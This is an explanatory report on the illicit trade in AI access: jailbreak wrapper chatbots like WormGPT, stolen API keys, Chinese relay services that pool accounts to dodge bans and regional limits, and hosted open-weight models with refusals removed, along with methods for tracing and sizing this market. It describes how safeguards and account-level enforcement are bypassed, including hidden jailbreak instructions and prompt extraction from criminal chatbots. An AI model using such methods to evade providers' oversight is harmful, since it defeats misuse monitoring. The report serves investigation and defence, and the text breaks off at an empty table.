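# Illicit markets for jailbroken and anonymous access to AI models, and where to intervene

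## What is sold, who buys it and how the trade began

The most capable AI models run in data centres, and people use them over the internet. A model's provider is the company that runs it, such as Anthropic for Claude, OpenAI for ChatGPT or Google for Gemini. Providers set the terms of use, including which countries they serve and what customers may do, and decide whose accounts to close. An illicit trade helps people get around these restrictions. Some sellers offer criminals a chatbot that will write phishing emails on request. Others sell stolen logins or pass customers' requests through other people's accounts, usually at a steep discount. People who want to suppress this trade often cite an earlier campaign that hurt spam-advertised shops by cutting off their card payments. How well that approach would work here depends on what the sellers sell and who their customers are.

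### How access normally works

A customer opens an account and pays either a flat monthly fee or for the amount used. Customers who pay by use get an API key, a secret string that lets their software send requests to the model. They pay for every token (a word or part of a word) sent to or generated by the model. Anyone who copies the key can spend the owner's money until someone revokes it. Okta's *free tokens for sale*, a mid-2026 post from the identity-security company, calls static keys "the currency of the gray market" because a leaked one does not expire by itself.

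The rules for opening an account have become stricter. Anthropic has the most rigorous geographic blocking, as Qian explains in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*. The company requires a phone number, a credit card from outside China and a matching billing address. In September 2025 it also barred any firm more than half owned by companies based in regions it doesn't serve, such as China. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie.

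Safeguards then apply to each request. Cisco Talos, a security research group, distinguishes alignment (training that makes the model itself decline harmful requests) from guardrails (extra checks that run in real time). A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what these safeguards should prevent. Providers also look for patterns across many conversations and close the accounts behind them. For example, Anthropic found and banned a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce search-engine spam. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from hacking to biological misuse.

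Jailbreak sellers target alignment and guardrails, which apply to the text of a request regardless of who sends it. The relay trade targets monitoring and bans, which apply to accounts and lose most of their effect when an account no longer corresponds to one user.

### Four products

A malicious chatbot service is a paid service that its seller advertises to criminals as an AI model without restrictions. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic study of these services, found that sellers build them in two ways. Some run a model that has no safeguards. Others sell a wrapper, a chat window that adds a hidden jailbreak instruction to each customer's request and sends it to a provider's ordinary model. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reports that by June 2026 most offerings were wrappers, adapted open-weight models or combinations of the two, and that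 few if any sellers had trained a model from scratch. Buyers pay for fewer restrictions, and wrappers also give them some anonymity because their requests reach the provider under the seller's key. The services are seldom good value, and some sellers take the money and deliver nothing.

Stolen accounts and keys give the buyer the genuine model with its refusals intact. The attractions are price and cover: the bill goes to the victim, and so does the blame, at least at first. Stolen-key resale, often called LLMjacking, is the version in which a seller charges model use to a victim's key. A stolen company account may also hold source code, legal drafts or customer data, which makes it worth more than the model use alone. Google reported in September 2026 that demand for such credentials had risen sharply and that some thieves' malware now searches the configuration files of coding assistants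 for keys, as SecurityBrief recounts. Stolen accounts do have a weakness from the buyer's side. One seller told Okta's researchers that a freshly created account was better than a hacked one, because a hacked one was more likely to get shut down. (The same seller had a record of defrauding customers.)

A relay service is an unauthorised reseller that forwards customers' requests to a provider through accounts it controls. Chinese developers call it a transfer station, and MITRE lists it as *AI Service Proxies* in a catalogue of attack techniques. The customer pays the relay and receives a key issued by the relay. The relay spreads customers' requests across a set of accounts or keys, called its account pool. It sends each request through one of them and passes the answer back. Legitimate aggregators such as OpenRouter do much the same job technically, but they have agreements with the providers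 and charge standard rates.

A relay usually leaves the model's own safeguards in place because the genuine model answers the request. If Claude would decline a direct customer's request for malware, it should also decline that request through a relay. But the provider sees only the relay's network address and a pooled account, not the person asking, so if it bans the account, the user continues through another. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes relays and similar tools as designed to bypass guardrails as well as billing limits. That is true of enforcement tied to accounts, but forwarding a request doesn't by itself make a model more compliant. If the relay substitutes a cheaper model for the one the buyer paid for, the buyer gets the cheaper model's safeguards instead.

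A relay also hides its users from the AI provider but not from its own operator, who can read every prompt and answer. Qian reports claims by Chinese developers that some operators make their profit mainly by selling these logs, though she could not verify how common that is.

The last product is a hosted open-weight model with its refusals removed. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's control. Further training can remove the model's alignment, and several models altered this way are free to download. Larger models give better answers but need more computing power than most people own, so sellers run them on servers and charge for access. No provider monitors the conversations, and the only company that can cut off the service is the one renting out the server.

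Even without such alteration, open-weight models refuse less often than closed ones. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports a test with 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts. The leading open-weight model gave a violating answer 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two under 1%.

| Product | Fewer restrictions? | Anonymity? | Lower price? | Who can cut it off |
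|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious chatbot service | Yes, if the seller is honest | From the provider, if there is one | Seldom | The provider or host behind it |
| Stolen account or key | No | Use appears under the victim's name | Yes, the victim pays | The victim or the provider |
| Relay service | Rarely | From the provider, but not from the relay | Yes | The provider, account by account |
| Hosted open-weight model, refusals removed | Yes | From the developer, but not from the host | Varies | The host |

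Sellers don't always fit neatly into one of these categories. A malicious chatbot service may run on a hosted open-weight model, and a relay may stock its pool with accounts bought with stolen cards. An investigator therefore has to find out which models and accounts a storefront uses before deciding whom to ask for help.

### Who buys

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of relay services, attributes their spread to high prices, payment barriers and regional restrictions. Law-abiding users face these obstacles too. Qian lists professors, students, hobbyists, tech workers and companies among relay customers in China, along with small resellers who buy wholesale. The business operates fairly openly. According to The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* (October 2026), one occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing's university district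 said that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other models.

Other customers are more worrying. A China-linked espionage group that targets governments in South and Southeast Asia has used software that pools accounts from several providers, according to Google's analysts. AI developers who want to copy a stronger model also need many accounts, because they do it by distillation, which means collecting the model's answers in bulk and training a cheaper model on them. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that one proxy network used for this had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House both mistake such networks for tools purpose-built for a few laboratories, when the networks rest on a much larger public market.

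Ordinary cybercriminals mostly want the same AI products as everybody else. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied nearly 98,000 AI-related threads from cybercrime forums and found that most adoption was of mainstream products. Forum users asked for free access to malicious chatbot services fairly often, but said very little about whether the services were useful. Forum posts are an imperfect guide to what people do in private, but logs from attackers' own machines support the same conclusion. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analysed prompts that attackers typed into tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

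Any estimate of these groups' shares is a guess. Okta judged that Chinese-language sellers appear to outnumber English-language criminal ones and to operate at a much larger scale; one of the English-language services it examined had 881 users. Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* that the security firm Team Cymru measured terabytes of relay traffic but could not read the prompts. The firm therefore could not tell distillation from other uses.

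Harmful requests are hard for defenders to pick out because they pass through the same pooled accounts as a much larger volume of homework and debugging. Closing a pool cuts off far more coders than criminals, so the number of closed accounts is a poor measure of harm prevented. After a closure, a student who wanted cheap coding help can move to a lawful Chinese model, while someone who was paying for anonymity will probably look for another relay.

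The mix also affects who will cooperate, because a payment company has more reason to act on a breach of US law than of a software company's terms of service. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) states that the US government bars users in China from tools like Claude and ChatGPT, and treats relays as a way around export controls. Qian and Okta instead describe restrictions set by the providers, alongside China's own rules. Their account fits the details better, since the measures that keep Chinese users out of Claude are Anthropic's terms and sign-up checks.

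Chinese law forbids unregistered AI services, but small relays mostly go unpunished, and Qian sees little official interest in stopping developers from using American models. The Ministry of State Security did warn developers about relays in June 2026, but its concern was leaked data (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*).

### From WormGPT to the relay trade

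WormGPT went on sale in June 2023 on Hack Forums, an underground forum, about seven months after ChatGPT's release. It ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model from 2021. WormGPT's 23-year-old Portuguese creator told Krebs on Security (2023) that roughly 200 customers had paid, and conceded that testers would find "no difference from any other uncensored AI". He had also begun blocking some subjects, including ransomware. The interview, published on 8 August, gave his real name. The service closed the same day, and its makers blamed the publicity.

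Lin and colleagues identified 14 malicious chatbot services in listings up to October 2023, and dated ten of them to July or August of that year. Some were plain wrappers around OpenAI's models. New sellers later revived the WormGPT brand. Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, got access to two versions advertised on BreachForums, another criminal forum, in October 2024 and February 2025, and used jailbreaks to make each chatbot disclose its hidden instructions. The earlier version ran on Mistral's open-weight Mixtral model, and the later one was a wrapper around xAI's Grok model.

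Both identifications rest on what the chatbots disclosed under prompting, which is weaker evidence than inspecting the sellers' servers would provide. The Mixtral identification is better supported, because that chatbot also gave technical details that match Mixtral's design. If the findings are right, the two services need different treatment even though they share a name. xAI could look for the telltale instructions and revoke the seller's keys. But anyone can host Mixtral without Mistral's involvement, as The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* points out. Rapid7 now treats WormGPT as a generic label and says the modern versions share no code with the original.

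Resale of ordinary access is about as old as the jailbreak trade. Hughes and colleagues saw forum threads about reselling OpenAI credit pick up at around the same time as threads about WormGPT and jailbreaks. Resale got far less press but grew into the larger business. Sellers were offering Claude on the Chinese shopping site Taobao in 2025. By June 2026, promoters on short-video platforms were calling relay reselling the most profitable small business of the year, according to the China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) report *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026). In September, Team Cymru put the number of relay servers above 80,000.

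### Chokepoints and the spam precedent

A chokepoint is a resource that many sellers depend on, that few suppliers offer and that is slow or costly to replace. Nearly all of the first 10,867 relays that Team Cymru confirmed ran one of two programs from a single developer. These programs are not a chokepoint because the code is public and other users have copied the newer program's project more than 8,000 times, so removing the original would have little effect.

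Replacement cost is what a seller must spend, in money or time, to restore a lost resource. It looks low for a banned relay account, because suppliers can have a new relay running within hours, according to Qian. Displacement is the movement of buyers or sellers to another product, place or method after an intervention. The WormGPT imitators are an early example among sellers. Displacement can still leave a defender better off if the substitute is more expensive, less capable or easier to monitor.

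People cite spam as a precedent because it once looked just as hopeless. The shops that advertised pills and counterfeit goods by spam could replace a blocked website or mailing machine almost at once. Around 2010, academic researchers made test purchases to see what the shops delivered and who handled the money. They found that nearly all the card payments went through a handful of acquiring banks, which accept card payments on a merchant's behalf. Few banks would take such merchants, and finding a new one was slow, so complaints that closed merchant accounts hurt the shops in a way that years of blocking websites had not. Relay services are less exposed to this pressure because their Chinese customers commonly pay through WeChat or Alipay, and 40 of the 100 services that Chainalysis surveyed also took cryptocurrency.

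## Tracing the supply chain from account to buyer

Tracing this trade requires following both the requests and the money, because they take different routes. The buyer's request reaches the provider, but the buyer's payment may stop at the relay. The relay may use free credits, so that the provider receives no money, or pay the provider with stolen cards.

### One request and one payment

In a May 2026 investigation for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described how a developer in China might buy access to Claude for coding. The developer picks a relay, perhaps from a public list that ranks relays by price and uptime, and pays by WeChat or Alipay. The usual rate is one yuan (about 14 US cents) for tokens that would cost a dollar from Anthropic. On marketplaces such as Taobao, the payment often buys credits that the seller issues, according to Unit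 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. These credits exist only in the seller's own books, so they become worthless if the seller disappears.

The developer then points the coding software at the relay's server instead of Anthropic's. A program on that server, called a gateway, checks the developer's key, deducts the cost from the balance and forwards the request through one of the pooled accounts. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-source gateways and found that none of them tied each customer to a separate provider account by default. Each customer's work may therefore be spread across many accounts and mixed with other people's.

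Some buyers deal with a relay directly, and others go through the small resellers. Still others use a company's product that has relay access built in, and they may not know that a relay handles their data.

The relay also needs a steady supply of new accounts. Account merchants register these in bulk or acquire them from others. They rely on other suppliers for foreign phone numbers to receive sign-up codes, cards that can pay a foreign bill, and network connections that appear to come from a permitted country. Where a provider checks identity, they also need forged documents or real people willing to pass the check. Qian also mentions reverse engineers, who study Anthropic's software for shortcuts and for signs that its detection methods have changed.

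| Role | What it supplies | Main customers | Who else probably holds records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone-verification seller | Foreign numbers that receive sign-up codes | Account merchants | Phone companies |
| Card merchant | A way to pay foreign bills from China | Account merchants, relays | Card issuers |
| Identity broker | Forged documents, or people who pass the check | Account merchants | Identity-check companies |
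| Account merchant | Accounts in bulk | Relays | The provider or cloud company |
| Relay service | A key, a prepaid balance and forwarding | Developers, companies, resellers | Payment companies, web hosts |
| Secondary reseller | Small packages of access | Individuals | Shopping sites, payment companies |

To apply this general map to a particular storefront, an investigator has to replace each role with a name and record the evidence for each name. A test purchase can show which payment company took the money. A seller's post about where the accounts come from is only a claim, and the investigator should label it as one, because sellers have reasons to make their supply sound cheap, plentiful or harmless.

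### Why the chain survives the loss of one operator

Almost nobody runs the whole chain, according to Qian. Most participants control one or two links and make their money there. If a provider closes a relay's accounts, the relay buys more. If the relay shuts down, a newcomer can soon replace it, because the gateway software is public, the account merchants still have stock, and the customers still want Claude.

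The newcomer can find customers quickly too. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a market that already has price-comparison sites and affiliate programmes, which typically pay promoters a commission for each customer they bring in. One directory runs a daily lottery for API keys and publishes the list of entries before each draw so that players can check the result. Lenhard counted 3.6 million visits a month to the ten busiest relays he tracks. These directories are a convenient place for a defender to start mapping the market, since relays have to advertise in them to attract business.

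Lenhard, a software engineer, ran into the problem while working on an AI gateway. His chain has four layers, running from card and account merchants down to developers, and closely resembles Qian's. The agreement is reassuring about the roles, but both accounts depend heavily on what people in the trade say about it. Qian relied on desk research and informal conversations. Lenhard's main source was a single Chinese-language forum thread, as Willison (2026) points out in a blog note on the article.

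It is harder to establish how many independent suppliers provide the relays with accounts. If hundreds of merchants compete, closing one will have little effect. But if a few wholesalers stock most of the account pools, shutting them down could disrupt thousands of storefronts whose websites don't reveal that they share suppliers.

A test that Sun and colleagues designed to measure a privacy leak might also reveal such hidden connections. Providers keep a temporary record of long texts they have recently processed, called a prompt cache, so that they can handle repeats with less computation. They also report how many tokens of each request came from the cache. Customers who share a provider account usually share its cache, so if one sends a long text and another soon sends the same text for the first time, the provider reports cached tokens for the second request.

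Four requests can test whether two accounts share a cache. Account A sends a long random text, account B sends the same text, A repeats it, and B sends an unrelated one. If the accounts share a cache, only the second and third requests show cached tokens. If an investigator opened A at one storefront and B at another, a positive result would mean that both storefronts use the same provider account somewhere upstream, either because they share a pool or because one resells the other's access. A study called *CacheTracer* already uses this kind of signal to uncover dependencies among resellers, according to *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

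A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the relay may have picked a different account from the same pool, the cached text may have expired, or the relay may have hidden or altered the token count. Investigators would need to repeat the test many times before treating two storefronts as separate.

### Where the cheap access comes from

A relay can undercut the official price only if it gets its accounts for less than their use would normally cost. Sellers have several ways of doing this, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

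**Free credits** are the best-documented source. Cloud companies and AI providers give new customers a small balance to try their services, and an account merchant can collect it repeatedly under different names. Okta found an English-language relay called Poison Claude whose operators said on their website that they pooled accounts with bonus credits, routed each request to one of them and charged customers 5 to 15% of the official price per token. Their example was the $100 that Amazon's cloud business offers new customers, who can spend it on Claude through a service called Bedrock. Okta confirmed that Amazon made this offer in July 2026, with another $100 for completing certain tasks.

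Okta also found a status page that the operators had left public. It listed 881 registered users, 872 of them active. That number is more credible than an advertising claim because the operators seem to have exposed it by mistake, although registered users don't necessarily pay. The origin of the pooled accounts is less certain. Okta thought they were probably registered fraudulently, but it inferred this from the site's own explanation and from Amazon's offer. If the explanation is true, the accounts belong to Amazon's customers, and an investigator would need to ask Amazon about them rather than only Anthropic.

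Companies that lose money to this abuse provide evidence that does not depend on sellers. Lenhard saw people create accounts in bulk to collect credits at the gateway where he worked. Stripe, which processes payments for many AI companies, suspected that 7.4% of sign-ups at such companies involved one person using multiple accounts, according to figures Hou and colleagues cite. Some of those people probably only wanted a second free trial. Emily Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI, described a more expensive version to Fortune (2026), in which attackers run up large bills "that they never intend to pay". The bills can grow very fast because software consumes the tokens.

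In one case, attackers created thousands of fake accounts at Kilo Code, a company that makes a coding assistant, to claim free credits. They then sold the accounts or routed other people's requests through them for profit. Hou and colleagues take this case from Stytch, a fraud-prevention company writing about its own customer, so the source has a commercial interest. Still, it describes the trade from the victim's side, which most reports do not.

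**Startup and education discounts** can be worth far more per account. Google offers AI startups up to $350,000 in credits, and Anthropic offers $25,000 to $100,000. A second relay that Okta examined attributed its low prices to startup credit. Its instructions included a sample answer with an identifier in the format of Google's cloud service, which is consistent with this claim. However, when Okta tested the relay, none of the answers carried that identifier. The relay may have changed suppliers after the instructions were written, or the claim may never have been true. Qian lists company and university discounts among the sources that participants discuss, but gives no figures for them.

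**Split subscriptions** rely on flat-rate plans, which give a customer who uses them to the limit far more tokens than the same money would buy at the provider's pay-per-use rate. A relay can buy a $200-a-month Claude plan and divide it among several customers, giving each an hourly allowance. Some resellers also buy quota that other subscribers leave unused. Anyone can check from the published prices that this would be profitable, but Qian's evidence that relays do it comes from public discussions among people in the trade. The method breaches the subscription terms but requires no theft or false identity, so it is harder to interest the police, and banks have no defrauded cardholder to act for.

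**Payment fraud** reduces the cost further. Lenhard describes operators who pay by card, use the model, and then dispute the charge. Others use stolen cards, or fund an account with a prepaid card, which presumably prevents the provider from collecting more than the card's fixed limit. Qian reports that accounts bought with stolen cards can enter a pool at almost no cost to the operator, but she could not establish what share they make up. Card issuers and providers are better placed to find out, because both have records of disputed charges.

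**Stolen keys** shift the cost to a victim. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 for use he had not authorised, and an organisation that lost nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud. The bills prove that someone used the keys without permission, but not whether that person was a relay operator with hundreds of customers or a single thief who used many tokens, and the two call for different investigations.

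**Chatbots and free web products** are the last source. If the support chatbot on a company's website will discuss any topic, outsiders can use it as a general-purpose model while the company pays for every answer. Lenhard's employer also suffered this kind of abuse. Hou and colleagues cite another case, reported by the software company Vercel, in which someone used the restaurant chain Chipotle's support bot to power coding tools.

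Any business that gives away model use, even if it doesn't make models, can end up supplying a relay without knowing it. Lenhard guesses that identity checks at Anthropic and its rivals will push more of the abuse towards these businesses. This fits what he saw at the gateway, where abusers moved on from the free credits to the support chatbot.

### Free web products repackaged as an API

Most AI companies let people use a model for free, within limits, through a website or app meant for a person typing questions. Some programmers write software that imitates the website's traffic and returns the model's answers through an API, so that any program can use the model without paying. Hou and colleagues systematically searched for such projects on GitHub, the main public site for sharing code.

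The researchers first collected 100 candidate projects by hand and confirmed 76. They used these to work out what to look for, then ran 24 searches that returned 5,181 distinct projects. To qualify, a project had to get free model use from a product meant for people, offer its own API, and pass requests from that API to the product. The researchers removed lists and tutorials, then kept the projects that offered a suitable API. An AI coding agent traced where each remaining project sent its requests, and the team checked whether the product receiving them was really free. After reviewing every provisional match by hand and adding the projects from the first stage, they had 513 qualifying projects.

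The review found that three of the 510 included projects did not qualify. A check of 100 rejected projects found two that should have been included. At that rate, about 90 of the roughly 4,500 rejected projects were wrongly excluded, but this estimate is rough because it rests on only two errors. The search also could not find projects outside GitHub or in private storage, where a relay operator would probably keep code that gave it an advantage.

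The 513 projects contain 1,588 access paths to 64 services. Each path is a separate route through the code, so one project can have several to the same service. Merging paths that share the same kind of API, service and method of sending requests leaves 682, which is a better indication of how many distinct connections exist.

Of the 513 projects, 477 (93%) dated from 2026, and 78 to 91 new ones appeared each month between August and October. Some of this apparent rapid growth is copying. More than half of the projects contained code changes older than the project itself, and 90 of them shared changes with at least one other. The November 2026 search also missed projects that GitHub or their owners had already deleted, which makes the activity look more recent than it is.

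Ten projects had 89% of the stars, which GitHub users award to projects they like or want to find again, while the typical project had one. Stars do not measure use, and several of the most-starred projects are larger tools that offer free access as just one feature. Changes made after a project's creation were less concentrated than stars, but ten projects still accounted for 41.5% of them. The researchers could follow 199 projects for three full months after the month of their creation, and 110 of these received no further changes in that time.

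For a defender, it may matter more that few people maintain these projects than how many stars the projects have. Code that imitates a website tends to break when the website changes, and someone then has to repair it. If a popular project disappears, copies will remain, but they may stop working unless someone keeps them up to date. It is uncertain how much this protects a provider, since a capable programmer with a coding agent could probably take over the repairs.

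The supply side is concentrated too. Just over half of the projects used at least one of four free websites: DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT. DeepSeek was the most common, with 105 projects. Five of the ten most-starred projects relied on free access to one of two coding tools, Google's Antigravity and Amazon's Kiro. Changing a few free offers would therefore affect a large part of this activity, including many projects unrelated to getting around restrictions on China, such as those that use DeepSeek and Qwen, which are Chinese products that appeal because they are free.

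Some of these projects could supply a commercial relay, but Hou and colleagues did not measure how many do, and a hobbyist may run one at home for personal use. The clearest technical sign of larger-scale use is account rotation, in which the software switches among several accounts to combine their free allowances. It appeared on 304 paths, or 19%. In April 2026 the maintainer of one DeepSeek project complained that operators were registering accounts in bulk and using the software to relay requests for other people, which suggests that at least some of the free code is used in the trade.

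The study also leaves out paid subscriptions and ordinary developer accounts, so its totals don't cover the split plans and stolen keys that other relays use. Its review of contracts is still useful for the whole trade. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could obtain, 58 explicitly banned at least one of the practices involved, such as automated access or account sharing. A few did not address redistribution itself, so those providers would have to base their case on how the relay obtained access. Hou and colleagues reported all 513 projects to GitHub and notified the services concerned.

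### Selling the customers' logs

Chinese developers call the relay business "one fish, three meals" because operators make money in three ways. They mark up cheap access, cheat customers by delivering a weaker model or inflating the token count, and sell logs of customers' prompts and answers.

These logs could be valuable for training another model because many customers use coding agents. A long session may contain a company's source code, a detailed record of how Claude solved a problem, and a sign that the customer accepted the result. But the developers' claim that logs bring in most of the profit is unverified, and Qian could not establish whether operators collect logs systematically or who buys them.

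Some datasets of Claude's reasoning have appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Qian found no clear source for several of them, and the security company SOCRadar says some appear to come from relay logs. This is weak evidence of a trade in logs, because someone with ordinary accounts and enough money could have produced the same data. It would also be odd for operators to publish logs for free when selling them is supposedly how they make their profit.

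There is better evidence that some operators search the traffic for things to steal. Coin Insider reports an experiment in which researchers bought access to 28 paid relays and collected another 400 free ones. They sent login details for Amazon's cloud through the relays as bait, and 17 of the services touched them. One service took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose private key the researchers had exposed. The experiment found theft, not the sale of training data, but it shows that some operators do more than forward what they receive.

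On the map, a buyer of logs would be a second source of income for the relay, with its own payment route. A relay with that income could sell access for less than its accounts cost, or give it away. It could also survive an attack on its customers' payments for longer than a spam-advertised pill shop, which earned its money from the people who ordered pills. Low prices don't prove that a relay is selling logs, because farmed credits or stolen cards cost so little that an operator could offer a 90% discount and still make a profit.

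A defender could test the claim directly by adapting the bait experiment. They would send a different piece of invented code through each relay and then search for it in datasets that people publish or offer for sale. A match would identify the relay that leaked the log, and buying the dataset could show who received the money.

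## Measuring prices, sales and the size of the market

"The size of the market" can mean several different amounts. Suppose a relay customer in China pays 100 yuan at the usual rate of one yuan per dollar's worth of tokens. The seller takes in about $14, but the customer can use tokens with an official price of $100. The provider may receive part of a subscription fee if the relay splits a plan, or nothing if it runs on free credits. Someone planning to interrupt payments needs to know the seller's revenue, while a provider short of computing power cares more about the official value of the tokens. Published estimates tend to conflate these amounts, and many start from advertised prices, which are weaker evidence than any of them.

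### Counting advertisements

The cheapest method is to crawl marketplaces, using software to copy every listing, and then pick out the relevant ones. *Malla* (Lin et al., 2024), a study of malicious chatbot services, collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums by searching for 145 terms related to language models. Only 25 of these listings advertised a malicious chatbot service. They appeared on five of the nine sites between April and October 2023 and promoted 14 services in total.

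The study's better-known total of 212 includes 198 free chatbots that people had built on two public hosting sites, Poe and FlowGPT, so using it as a count of paid services overstates the number of paid services about fifteenfold.

The study's price range, $5 to $199, also needs care because it mixes different units. Some sellers charged once, others charged monthly, and two sold bundles of messages. The cheaper bundle, at 78 cents for 50 messages, falls below the range. Lin and colleagues note that a conventional piece of malware cost $399, twice as much as the most expensive chatbot, but the chatbot's price was $199 a month, so its buyer would have spent more than $399 by the third month.

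Crawling can overstate supply because sellers post repeatedly and old advertisements tend to stay up. One vendor had posted 11 of the 25 listings. In March 2024, 24 of the listings were still up, but only four of the nine services the researchers had obtained still worked. Three of the other five had stopped working when OpenAI retired the models they used. A crawl also misses services sold elsewhere. The nine sites crawled did not include Telegram, the messaging app through which many such services now reach their customers, according to Rapid7.

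### Buying access

A test purchase shows who takes the money, what the seller actually charges and whether anything arrives. Lin and colleagues obtained nine of the 14 services, two as free samples and seven by paying. Three other sellers, including WormGPT's, took payment and sent nothing. DarkBERT's vendor became suspicious when the researchers asked about the service's performance, and refused to sell.

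As that refusal suggests, the main bias arises because careful sellers screen out customers who look like investigators. The services that investigators manage to buy may therefore come from more careless sellers, or from those with the least to hide. A single purchase also shows only the price for a new customer. Regulars may pay less, and small resellers who buy wholesale almost certainly do.

### Estimating orders from order numbers

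Many shops number their orders in sequence and print the number on the receipt, so a researcher who buys from the same shop twice can estimate how many orders it took in between. Kanich and colleagues (2011) used this method in *Show Me the Money* to estimate the sales of spam-advertised shops. They treated the gap between the order numbers as an upper limit on the orders placed in that time.

Take an invented relay. An investigator buys credit on a Monday and receives order number 48,210. A second purchase exactly a week later gets number 49,330. If the shop adds one to the counter for each order, then:

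49,330 − 48,210 − 1 = 1,119

Other customers therefore placed at most 1,119 orders that week, a count that excludes the investigator's own second order. This is an upper limit because many shops issue an order number before the customer pays, so the count includes abandoned checkouts and failed payments.

Turning this into revenue takes two more numbers, and the receipts supply neither. Suppose that 60% of orders end in a payment and that the average payment is 50 yuan, or about $7. Weekly revenue is then:

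1,119 × 0.6 × $7 ≈ $4,700

If every order were paid for, the revenue estimate would be about $7,800. If 60% were paid for but the average payment were 200 yuan, it would be about $18,800. The estimate depends heavily on these guesses, while the limit on orders depends only on the counter working as assumed. An investigator should therefore report the limit separately and give the revenue as a range.

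The $4,700 is also far less than the official price of the tokens, which would be more than $33,000 if those customers paid one yuan for each dollar's worth.

A few extra purchases can reveal some of the problems with this method. Two orders placed a minute apart should have close, rising numbers. If they don't, the shop may be using random numbers or skipping some. Skipped numbers only make the limit too high, but separate counters for each payment method can make it too low. The investigator also has to check who issued the number, because a reference on a WeChat receipt may come from the payment company and include the orders of thousands of unrelated merchants in its count.

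Orders are harder to interpret for relays than they were for most pill shops. Relay customers top up a balance and spend it over days or months, so orders do not track use, and one large order may come from a reseller with hundreds of customers. The method still needs little money and no access to the seller's systems, and an investigator can repeat it every week to see whether orders are rising or falling.

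### Leaked databases and exposed counters

A genuine copy of the seller's own records is better than any of this. In *Swiped*, Aliapoulios, Ballard and colleagues (2021) studied a database that an unknown intruder had copied from a large shop for stolen payment cards. It covered January 2015 to January 2019.

The researchers first checked whether they could trust the database. Its listings matched copies that security companies had earlier made of the shop's public pages, and its order table included test purchases that investigators had made for banks. The researchers also recalculated what the shop owed its suppliers for 8,505 batches of cards, and their result differed from the shop's in only 16. Of about 260,000 Bitcoin addresses in the database, 96.2% appeared on the public blockchain, the shared ledger of all Bitcoin transactions.

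The shop's records show that advertisements can be a badly misleading guide to revenue. The shop listed more than 19 million cards, but 60% never sold, even though prices started at 21 cents. An earlier study had put the price of a card at $20 to $30, which matched the shop's initial price for new stock, but buyers often waited for discounts. Multiplying 19 million listings by $20 to $30 would give $380 million to $570 million, but the shop took in close to $104 million. It kept an estimated $24 million of that before paying for staff and servers.

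The error may not run in the same direction for AI access. The card shop sold each card only once, so its sales could not exceed its listings. A relay can sell access repeatedly, so one advertisement can lead to any number of sales. Leaked records would be valuable here too, because a relay's gateway records could show both the money it took and the tokens it delivered. But they would describe only one seller, which might be unusual because intruders do not pick their targets at random.

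Sometimes a seller exposes just one number, as the relay Poison Claude did when it left a count of 881 registered users on a public page. Such a count can differ from the number of customers. The card shop's database held 89,196 user accounts, but removing people who had never bought or sold anything and merging duplicates left 67,812 buyers, so the raw count was too high by almost a third. A relay's count could also be too low, because one registered user may be a company or a reseller.

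### Following cryptocurrency

Bitcoin and Ethereum payments are public, so anyone who knows a seller's address can add up the payments it receives. Lin and colleagues found one Bitcoin address and one Ethereum address that WormGPT used. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023, the two received 84 payments worth $28,325, or roughly $16,000 a month. These figures measure actual payments rather than asking prices, and the researchers checked that the amounts fitted WormGPT's prices.

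The monthly figure is less than 1% of the card shop's average, although they called the sum staggering. It also covers WormGPT's first weeks of fame, so it would be a poor guide to a normal year.

It is also unclear what all the payments were for. A month's subscription cost €109, but the Bitcoin payments averaged almost $1,000 and the Ethereum payments $27. A few large purchases probably account for much of the total. WormGPT's creator had said that about 200 customers paid, but the records contain only 84 payments, so he probably either had other addresses or exaggerated. The records also continue for five weeks after the service closed, so some of the income may have come from people paying for a chatbot that was no longer available.

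Blockchain tracing undercounts sales whenever the investigator doesn't know all of a seller's addresses. An investigator who found only two of the card shop's 260,000 addresses would see almost none of its business without linking the rest. For relays whose customers pay by WeChat or Alipay, the blockchain will show only a small and unrepresentative part of sales.

### What sellers ask for now

No current source reports what buyers of AI access pay on average, so the figures below are asking prices. The origin of each figure matters because repetition alone can make a number look well supported.

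*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats the claim from Qian's ChinaTalk investigation that relays sell Claude tokens for as little as a tenth of the normal price, so the two are a single source. Okta's figure for Poison Claude is separate.

The steepest discount was reported by Google's threat analysts, who found dark-web markets selling access to models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others at up to 97% off. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, discussed the trade with the Financial Times in September 2026, and Long Yue's *黑客盯上AI“金矿”* (2026) summarises the interview for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The 97% figure is for the best offer the analysts saw, and a typical one could be much more expensive.

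| Product | Asking price | Share of official price | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
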